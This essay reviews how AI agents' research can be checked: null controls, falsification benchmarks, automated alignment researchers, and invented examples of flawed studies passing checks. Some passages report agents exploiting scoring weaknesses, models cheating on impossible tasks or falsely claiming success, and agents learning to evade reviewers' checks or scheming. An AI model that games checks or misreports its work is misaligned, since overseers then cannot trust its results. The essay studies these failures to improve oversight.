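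In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control for prior knowledge. They give matched agents the same starting information and web pages as the original agent, but none of its experimental results, and test whether these agents can reach the same finding. If one does, the finding may not have depended on the experiments. For two results on real data, none of 96 attempts succeeded, which puts the chance of success below 4.7% with 99% confidence (0.953⁹⁶ ≈ 0.01). These results were not about interpretability, but Claude's recital of the circuit for John and Mary would have failed the same control. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of excluding that circuit.

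### Scrambling the data given to an agent

The idea behind random-weights controls, which test a method, can also be used to test an agent's whole analysis, from choosing a model to writing the conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that answer yes-or-no questions about tables of data, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

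The procedure compares 100 runs on the real data with 100 runs on data in which every column has been shuffled separately, so that no relationships remain. In both sets, the researchers also make small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- shuffling the column names
- stating before the question that the answer is surely yes, or surely no.

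The first of these is a simple distractor test. Two checks follow. In the *Yes check*, the average answer on the real data must be significantly above 50. In the *Overlap check*, answers on the real data must differ clearly from answers on the shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f* and *g* are the distributions of the two sets of answers. The overlap is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require it to be below 0.2.

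Five of 11 datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about Californian schools, passed the first but failed the second, which shows why the second check is useful. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset about mortgages, and both were significantly above 50. But its overlap was 0.280, compared with 0.102 for mortgages, so the agent's "yes" about schools was too similar to its answers to noise.

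Rewolinski and colleagues say that a yes is not well supported in six of the datasets. In five of these, the average answer was already no, so a user would be misled only by relying on a single run that answered yes. That can easily happen, since every dataset had at least one such run.

The agent sometimes also found strong relationships in the shuffled data. It misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest *p*-value. When asked how stable a conclusion was, the agent gave estimates that had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual stability on real data, and 0.18 on shuffled data.

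Rewolinski and colleagues suggest extending the checks to other fields. In interpretability, a laboratory could give a research agent a randomized network without saying so and count how often it still reports a circuit. Haklay and colleagues did something similar when they fully shuffled the experimental results, but they measured how well the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, not whether it reported finding nothing. The check would be routine, although 200 runs per question are expensive.

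### Reviewers from the second half of 2026

Most later systems also focus on whether the evidence supports the text. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which compares agent-written papers with their code and results. Its test material comes from 188 repositories. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that uses the authors' declarations to find the relevant code and plan how to run it. If something is missing, the agent can ask the authors for a repair or an explanation.

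*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests reviewers by planting errors. It takes 50 claims from a research agent's report, corrupts 25 of them in eight predetermined ways, and asks a coding agent to find the corrupted ones using the research records. This avoids relying on human reviewers, who may miss faults themselves, but it measures only how well the agent detects these eight kinds of error.

Automated reviewers that read only a paper's text have a poor record. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers altered papers to make the reasoning unsound. Automated reviewers did not score these papers significantly differently from papers with superficial changes.

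Judging an experiment's design is closer to what the decisive tests in interpretability required. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) measures this ability with 1,858 pairs of proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published machine learning paper. The other is the same except for one small edit, typically 2% of the text, that introduces a serious flaw. The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, is a confounded comparison, where something else changes along with the factor under study. A model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the sounder design both when that design comes first and when it comes second, so guessing would score 25%.

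Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. This understates the model's ability because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, and they estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid. But the model could compare the flawed design with a sound one, which a reviewer of a real study can't do.

When models answered wrongly, they sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, disclosed its weakness openly, or followed common practice. In one case, a model defended the flawed version because it matched the usual procedure in its field. A reviewer that defers to common practice would have had trouble judging ROME, because in 2022 researchers commonly treated a successful edit as confirmation of where a model stores a fact.

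## Whether AI agents can propose new failure hypotheses

Most automated reviewers in 2026 look for faults already described in a checklist or a set of planted errors. A reviewer that could form new failure hypotheses would be more valuable. Farquhar and colleagues formed one when they guessed that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds whatever feature is most prominent. AI agents are now good at several related skills, such as choosing experiments and constructing counterexamples, but there is much less evidence on whether they can propose new failure hypotheses.

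### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models and 24 human experts a set of eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model or expert only decided which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, using up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The main measure is

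compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score / computing time the model needed for it

The multiplier is 2 if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt at each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

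However, every task came with a score, so the models always had a measure of progress, which a reviewer of an interpretability claim does not have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four levels of originality: following an existing recipe, combining published components, changing the structure of one, or including a component not found in the literature. None reached the last level, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions reached it either, and 72% of them combined published components. People and models could evidently do well on these tasks without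 inventing anything, so TasteVal measures how well they choose and adapt known methods. These results therefore don't show whether models can invent new ones.

The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts' check is routine, and a pipeline could easily require models to run it.

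### Refuting a claim

Benchmarks that require models to refute something are closer to a critic's work. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 subtly wrong programs from programming competitions. For each program, the model had to construct a valid input for which the program gives a wrong answer. The set excludes cases where randomly generated inputs were enough. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although, judging by its competition rating, it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct program barely helped.

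Those models are now old. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) still says that frontier models struggle with falsification, but it bases this on 2025 benchmarks, and more recent results in mathematics look quite different. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models attempted 200 randomly sampled conjectures. They proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these solutions passed review by language models.

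Finding a counterexample to a program or a conjecture can take a lot of invention, but it is already clear what would count as one. A program is refuted by an input that produces a wrong output, and a conjecture by an object that satisfies its conditions but not its conclusion. No single example refutes the claim that a probe has found what a model knows, so someone had to work out what kind of evidence would count against that claim before anyone could test it by adding "Banana" to film reviews.

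POPPER, the system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), does design tests. It receives a hypothesis and a dataset, then works in a loop:

1. One agent proposes a test that could show the hypothesis to be false, taking into account which earlier tests worked.
2. A second agent rates how much the test's result would matter for the hypothesis, and the system drops the test if the rating is too low.
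3. A third agent runs the test on the data.
4. The system combines the results, with a preset limit on the risk of error and on the number of tests.

POPPER can therefore propose tests that aren't on any list, but only tests that can be run on existing data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) treats POPPER as proof that agents can attack a claim instead of building a persuasive story around it, but argues that they should also design new experiments to distinguish between rival explanations. Devbunova's test of evaluation awareness, for example, depended on prompts rewritten for the purpose.

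*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could rediscover published findings by designing their own studies. Agents did much worse when the finding depended on a controlled comparison. In one case, an agent inserted race labels into clinical notes that still contained other clues to the patients' demographic group, so it could not isolate the effect of the label. The best agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and later models may well do better.

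### Guessing the cause

The strongest evidence that agents can form failure hypotheses comes from systems that must guess a cause and then test it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such system, CHIVE, which tries to explain the behaviour of language models. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a model flags any unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

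In one investigation, Google's Gemma made a coding error in a function for random numbers. An AI agent, which had not been given a list of possible causes, concluded that the function's parameter names had led to the error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it. CHIVE has produced thousands of such investigations, and Karvonen and colleagues did not know the causes in advance.

Editing a prompt and measuring the change is a known procedure, so these experiments are adapted checks. But the agent chooses the part that depends on the particular claim, which a script can't do. Its guess about parameter names resembles Devbunova's guess about layout, but is much easier to make because the suspected cause is visible in the prompt and a wrong guess requires only another 30 responses. Most of the behaviours are also simple.

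Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so their evaluation used only the measured effect of each edit. They gave an agent a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. This measures how well agents judge experiments proposed by others, not how good the investigator's own guesses are. Some agents could also use an interpretability tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to read the model's activations, but none of them beat an agent that saw only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

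*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests whether agents notice a fault they haven't been told about. The agent measures the thermal properties of a material by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the temperatures. The material is a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the agent's simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. In one example, the fit looks nearly perfect, but the estimated conductivity is 12% too low.

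For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. Weston and colleagues score the range on a logarithmic scale:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the true value

Lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a confident wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent therefore gains nothing by hiding its doubts. These are the results for three of the nine models on tasks with missing physics, at their default settings:

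| Model | Ranges that contained the true value | Runs in which the model named the missing physics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% |

Fable's 89% is impressive, because it could easily have stopped looking once it had a good fit. The two best models often designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, for instance by heating the sample gently, rather than only reporting wider ranges to be safe. Opus improved more than tenfold at its highest reasoning settings, so its poor default result partly reflects limited reasoning.

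But the missing effects are well-known pitfalls of this kind of measurement, so the agents had to recall the right failure hypothesis at the right time, not form one that nobody had published. Sometimes they failed even at this. When heat escaped through the sides of the sample, Astra named the cause in 1 of 33 runs and Opus in none. In another group of tasks, the agents chose from a menu of simulators. Most models did well when the right simulator was on the menu but failed to notice when it wasn't, though only three tasks left it out. A reviewer that relies on a checklist could similarly fail to notice when the right test isn't on it.

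### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents seemed to do better than human researchers on an open problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was

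performance gap recovered = (accuracy of the method − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy of the weak model)

The task was to judge which of two chat responses is better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent their own methods and have them scored as often as they liked, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

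One of the agents' methods scored 0.93 and was built on CCS. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model's activations, gives more weight to training examples where the probe agrees with the weak model, and trains the strong model on them. Then it makes small random changes to the strong model and favours those that raise

fitness = average of (1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the model's probability that the first response is better, and *q* is the same probability after the two responses swap places. Like the CCS loss, the formula rewards consistency and confidence, and it has a similar weakness. If the model always prefers the longer response and that response comes first, then *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so the fitness is (1 − |1 − 1|) × |2 − 1| = 1, the highest possible value. The fitness is also 1 if the longer response comes second.

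The agents could use CCS safely because a separate server scored their predictions against true labels, which the agents did not have. If a probe had found length instead of quality, the score would probably have dropped, and the agent could have tried something else without having to suspect a distractor. CCS was designed for situations without true labels, where a reviewer would have to suspect one.

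The agents also tended to converge on the same few ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. They progressed faster and scored higher when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely defined starting direction. Agents that review a paper in parallel may likewise all overlook the same possible failure.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect that the signals they extracted from the larger model weren't good enough, and they had tried only one simple way of extracting them. Still, the agents' ideas tended to depend on the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

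The agents also found shortcuts in the datasets and weaknesses in the scoring. None of the researchers had predicted these, although they had put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game. This counts against trusting the agents' scores, but it is also some of the best evidence that agents can think of unexpected ways for a wrong result to look right, which a critic also needs to do. However, the agents had a strong incentive to find shortcuts, since each one raised their own score, and the study did not test whether they would find similar faults in other people's published work.

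In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce each of ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas. However, the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

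In the follow-up, human guidance did not help. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, and giving five parallel agents different human ideas made no difference either. It's not clear why this differs from the April study, but the agents in the follow-up began with a shared survey of the literature, and these tasks may have required less variety. Across the ten failures, the agents' scores kept rising while the diversity of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

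The ideas were not diverse. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Reusing published techniques works well when the literature already contains a good solution, but a new failure hypothesis is by definition missing from the literature. The agents may converge by default, though, rather than because they can't be more original. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any method that wasn't original enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In later behavioural audits, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

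Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimize if no benchmark for a failure exists. A critic is usually in this position, because no score can show that a claim is wrong until somebody has thought of the test.

### Why rediscovering the 2023 critiques proves little

A current model given the original CCS paper could propose distractor features from memory, just as Claude recited the circuit for John and Mary without any experimental results. The critique has been public since December 2023, and later papers and forum discussions explain it repeatedly. Proposing the right test would therefore not show that the model has the missing ability.

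A model can easily seem to be judging theories when it is recalling what it has learned about them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether an open-weight model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two theories reinterpreted the existing one. Some pairs came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right in 87% of trials with the real names and 48% with neutral labels, where chance was 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the episodes. Recall is probably part of the explanation, but accuracy also dropped from 83% to 25% on two artificial cases constructed as controls. The model presumably had no history of these cases to recall, so the names must have helped in some other way too.

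According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. Restricting its search tools doesn't remove that knowledge either. *IdeaScientist* (2026) blocks access to papers from 2026 onwards, but acknowledges that it can't fully control what the models already remember. As a precaution, it gave five models the titles of ten later papers and found no reliable recall of their contents.

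### A fair experiment

A fair test would use a model that cannot have read the critique:

1. Collect claims that a later test overturned, along with similar claims that survived serious testing.
2. For each claim, train a model only on text from before the critique, and give it the original paper.
3. Ask for a short, ranked list of tests and the result that each would give if the claim were false.
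4. Run the proposed tests, and count how often they expose the false claims and how often they wrongly reject the sound ones.

The evaluation needs to include sound claims because a model that sees only flawed papers could assume that something is wrong. The list of proposed hypotheses has to be short, or the model could succeed by including everything it can think of. Running the proposed tests is better than comparing them with the historical test, since a different test might be just as decisive.

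For CCS, the training text would have to end before December 2023, and preferably before March 2023, when Roger published his experiment with suffixes. The models that existed then are a poor choice, because GPT-4's multiplier of 0.03 in *TasteVal* suggests that we would learn very little about a model from late 2026 from GPT-4's failure. So somebody would have to train a powerful new model on old text.

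Researchers have already done this on a small scale to study history. Talkie, one of the models described in *Time Machine Experiments*, has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a training cutoff of 1913. To keep out later knowledge, Talkie's developers transcribed old documents with conventional software, because modern AI transcription tools sometimes insert recent facts, and TypewriterLM's developers took all of its instruction-training answers from documents older than the cutoff.

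As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for critiques of AI research. An easier alternative is to use papers that came out after a current model's training ended. The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* did this with four AI safety papers from 2026. It showed seven models the main finding of each paper, hid the follow-up experiments, and let the models propose up to 64 experiments at a time. An AI judge counted a proposal as a match only if it varied the same thing in the same way as a hidden experiment.

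Together, the models recovered all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 11 of 12 from another and 7 of 9 from a third. They recovered only 2 of 7 from the fourth, which was about models that misbehave only in certain contexts. The other five experiments connected this finding to a separate training technique, and no model made the connection. Even when the researchers revealed one of the five, three leading models proposed the most closely related experiment in only about a quarter of runs. Claude Fable 5 also proposed a second of the four still hidden, but no model proposed the other two.

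A commenter corrected the training cutoffs the post gave for some models, and the post's author accepted the correction. Both concluded that memorization probably didn't affect the results. A bigger limitation is that the hidden experiments extended or supported the papers' claims, so the models had to predict what careful authors would do next rather than find a test that would show those authors were wrong. The strict matching also gave no credit for other good ideas, and some of the unmatched proposals seemed sensible to the post's author.

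Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested several AI systems on a real error in a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the economist Jean Tirole. One step of a proof assumes that as a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach the rate in a simpler economy, but the interest rate can instead grow without limit. Toda and a co-author published the correction in May 2026, the same month Toda ran the tests. A working paper had been online since July 2025, so the models may have seen it, but all of them initially accepted Tirole's result.

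Toda, who already doubted the step, then asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro why it followed. The model recognized the gap, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample with a complete proof, different from the published one.

Toda claims in the abstract that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That seems too strong, because in two other papers ChatGPT Pro found the error from the first prompt, which named the proposition to check but not the faulty step in its proof. Corrections to both papers had been public since 2020 and 2023, so the model may have memorized them, or the errors may have been easier to find. The error in Tirole's proof was also hard for people to find, since it had gone uncorrected for four decades in a paper with more than 2,000 citations.

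## What a passed set of checks tells a reviewer

Nobody has yet shown that AI agents can reliably think of new ways for an interpretability result to be wrong, so a review pipeline today mostly runs tests that already exist. A study that passes all of them is less likely to be wrong than an untested one. How much less likely depends on how many studies have flaws that no existing test covers, and the tests can't measure that.

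### An invented example with 100 studies

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory receives 100 studies from its research agents, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. In 25 of the flawed studies the flaw is of a known kind, such as a score that a random network would match. In the other 15 it is of a kind that nobody has described. The laboratory's checks catch 80% of the known flaws and none of the unknown ones, and they wrongly fail 10% of the sound studies. The studies that pass are:

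- sound studies: 60 × 0.9 = 54
- studies with known flaws that the checks missed: 25 × 0.2 = 5
- studies with unknown flaws: 15

So 20 of the 74 studies that pass are flawed, or 27%. Before the checks it was 40%, so a pass is worth something, but not very much. A fail is stronger evidence, because 20 of the 26 studies that fail really are flawed. (The example ignores false alarms on flawed studies. Including them would lower the 27% to 25%.)

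If the laboratory improved its checks until they caught every known flaw, 15 of the 69 studies that passed (22%) would still be flawed. All of the remaining risk would come from unknown flaws, and further work on the same checks couldn't reduce it.

The agents may also learn to avoid what the checks look for. Suppose 30 of the 40 flawed studies now have unknown flaws and only 10 have known ones. The checks miss 2 of the 10 and all of the 30, so 32 of the 86 studies that pass are flawed, or 37%. A pass is then almost uninformative, since 40% of all the studies are flawed. Yet the pass rate has risen from 74% to 86%, which the laboratory could easily mistake for progress.

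This assumes that the agents replace known flaws with unknown ones. If they properly repaired those 15 studies instead, only about 20% of the studies that pass would be flawed. Both probably happen in practice. An agent that forgot to report error bars can add them, which improves the study. But if an agent claims that a probe detects evaluation awareness when the probe actually responds to the layout of test questions, the agent can revise the analysis until it passes every control on the list, and the claim will still be false. The pass rate would be about 85% if the agents repaired the flaws and 86% if they replaced them, so the laboratory couldn't tell from the pass rate which had happened.

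### Why errors may end up where reviewers don't look

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that something like the bad kind of learning is likely. They examine a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI systems safe. The plan ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Interpretability studies would be part of the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

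Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model says about a larger one. Human feedback on these tasks contains the same misjudgements, so agents trained on it will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss. Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that the agents' errors will be harder to find:

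- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of. It removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
- Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.
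- Agents produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.
- Some future arguments may be too complex for any person to follow.

The first of these explains the 37% in the example, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents will pass off bad work as good. But the testers could count these cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures can't show how many errors go unnoticed in ordinary research.

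*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's alignment agents, warns that the agents' good results on measurable failures may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues.

### Ten papers that count as three

A reviewer can also go wrong when combining studies that are each correct within their limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

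They give no numbers for this, so the ones here are invented. In this example, the model is as likely to be scheming as not before anyone reads the papers. A paper never finds anything suspicious in a harmless model and has a 50% chance of missing a scheming one. All ten papers find nothing. If they are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the probability that the model is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

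Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would find nothing whatever the model was like. Then

P(nothing found | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

P(scheming | nothing found) = 0.101 / (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9.2%

The figure of 9.2% is only slightly better than the 11% that three independent papers would give. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1%, but halving the doubt about the theory, from 10% to 5%, would lower it to 4.8%.

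Interpretability has had a case like this, when a single comparison by Hase and colleagues weakened the evidence in every study that had inferred where a model stores a fact from a successful edit. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable on its own data, but they all failed at once when prices fell. The commenter doubts that better methods of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the framework that produced it.

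### Interpretability as normal science

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about experimental work. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they mainly check whether a number went up. In what he calls *normal science*, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the data, and they can settle many disputes with more experiments. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

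Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research, including interpretability, as normal science. In one of his examples, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model works backwards to a false answer, then intervened on the relevant features to test their explanation. He thinks such work is in some ways easier to evaluate than biology, because researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model, and experiments run at computer speed. People have evaluated normal science fairly well, so he expects them to manage with AI-produced work of the same kind.

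The history of interpretability partly supports him. Ordinary experiments corrected the claims about fact storage and contrast-consistent search (CCS) within about a year. But each correction came after publication and depended on somebody suspecting the right problem. A year's delay does little harm to an academic debate, but it could do a lot if a company had already released a model because a probe classified it as honest.

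Carlsmith similarly argues that a mistake in AI capabilities research may waste a training run, whereas a mistake in a safety case may leave no second chance. He also regards the last step, combining diverse experiments into a judgement of risk, as at least partly conceptual, so his view is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than it first appears. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post that Bowkis and colleagues draw on, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. For most interpretability claims, the feedback is safe to get. Adding "Banana" to film reviews, for example, endangers nobody. It is unsafe to find out through deployment whether a claim was good enough to rely on.

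A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the two experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption about what one experiment measured, since the chemical probably clears the gap between two cells before the cells reabsorb it. The commenter expected some of Carlsmith's examples to contain similar errors.

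Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate an idea, not how they come up with it. Once somebody suggests that the 1-millisecond experiment measured something else, another experiment can test the suggestion. The commenter accepted the definition but pointed out that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, whereas they can't verify that nothing is missing when the reviewer says the paper looks fine.

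Carlsmith answered that this problem isn't special to alignment, since someone who asks an AI for a better network architecture also can't be sure that it has offered its best idea. He expects commercial pressure to produce solutions. He seems right about how hard the problem is, but a reviewer who misses a flaw accepts a false claim, whereas a company that misses a better architecture still has one that works.

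### Discounting and replication

A commenter in the discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper argues that readers will trust AI-produced research less, because they will know that some of it is bad without knowing which part, and may end up treating millions of AI papers as if they were thousands of human ones. The main loss would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is plausible, and a pass would not mislead a reader who knew that 27% of the passing studies were flawed. But the right discount depends on the number of unknown flaws, and the laboratory in the example would see nearly the same pass rate whether the true figure was 20% or 37%.

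Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment research is their own field. Replication guards well against bugs and lucky results, but it would not have helped with CCS, whose accuracy held up well when others repeated the experiments. Leike says his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear criteria, despite spending much of the year on them.

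### Dividing the work of review

The easiest decision is to run every routine check on every study. This mostly takes extra computing time. Comparing a result with one random network roughly doubles the amount of analysis, and comparing it with 20 multiplies it by about 21. The best evidence for running every check is that researchers took a long time to run simple ones on some well-known claims. In the example, however, 22% of the studies that pass are still flawed, even when the routine checks work perfectly.

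A study that fails and is then corrected should go through all the checks again, because the first review may have missed some faults. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models notice when a computer-readable version of some mathematics departs from the original. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items. Reviewing an interpretability study is a different task, but finding every fault in one is probably no easier.

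For adapted checks, somebody has to write down the details, such as which distractor to add or which parts of a network to randomize, preferably before seeing the results. In the same paper, when the context needed to settle what a statement meant was withheld, Astra usually supplied its own assumption and still gave a definite verdict. An automated reviewer told only to "run a distractor test" might similarly pick a distractor as weak as a change of tense and report a pass. Choosing well might take a person or agent that understands the claim minutes for a familiar type of probe and days for something like the best possible edit to an attention head, but these are guesses.

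Expert time is the scarcest resource, and spreading it evenly would waste most of it. Suppose an expert can examine ten of the 74 passing studies and finds half of the unknown flaws in them. Ten studies picked at random contain about two of the 15 unknown flaws, so he would find about one. He would do better to look for failure hypotheses for the claims that most other conclusions depend on. In the ten-paper example, halving the doubt about the shared theory helped far more than adding ten papers.

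Looking for new kinds of flaws is likely to take a lot of expert time. Bai and colleagues' experts needed 2.2 hours per study just to apply a fixed checklist, and an expert looking for a new kind of flaw may find nothing after a week. The evidence that this time is well spent is historical, since the new tests of storage, CCS and evaluation awareness all came from people who pursued a particular suspicion. As future work, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would measure the benefit directly. In one, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help under different review procedures. In another, non-experts work with agents on research problems that were solved after the agents' training ended, and the researchers vary how the team reviews its work.

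To direct experts to the right claims, a laboratory also needs to know which conclusions share an assumption. One participant in the discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper has been building an interface for this. It shows each study's hypothesis, a one-click replication script, and any datasets or assumptions the study shares with others. The developer might add a "falsifier" agent that works against the main one, but has not yet found a version of the interface useful enough to replace an ordinary workflow. An agent could instead select the few most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer would then have to trust its selection.

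It also makes sense to use reviewers that don't run on the author's model, although the benefit may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

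effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if they had been independent.

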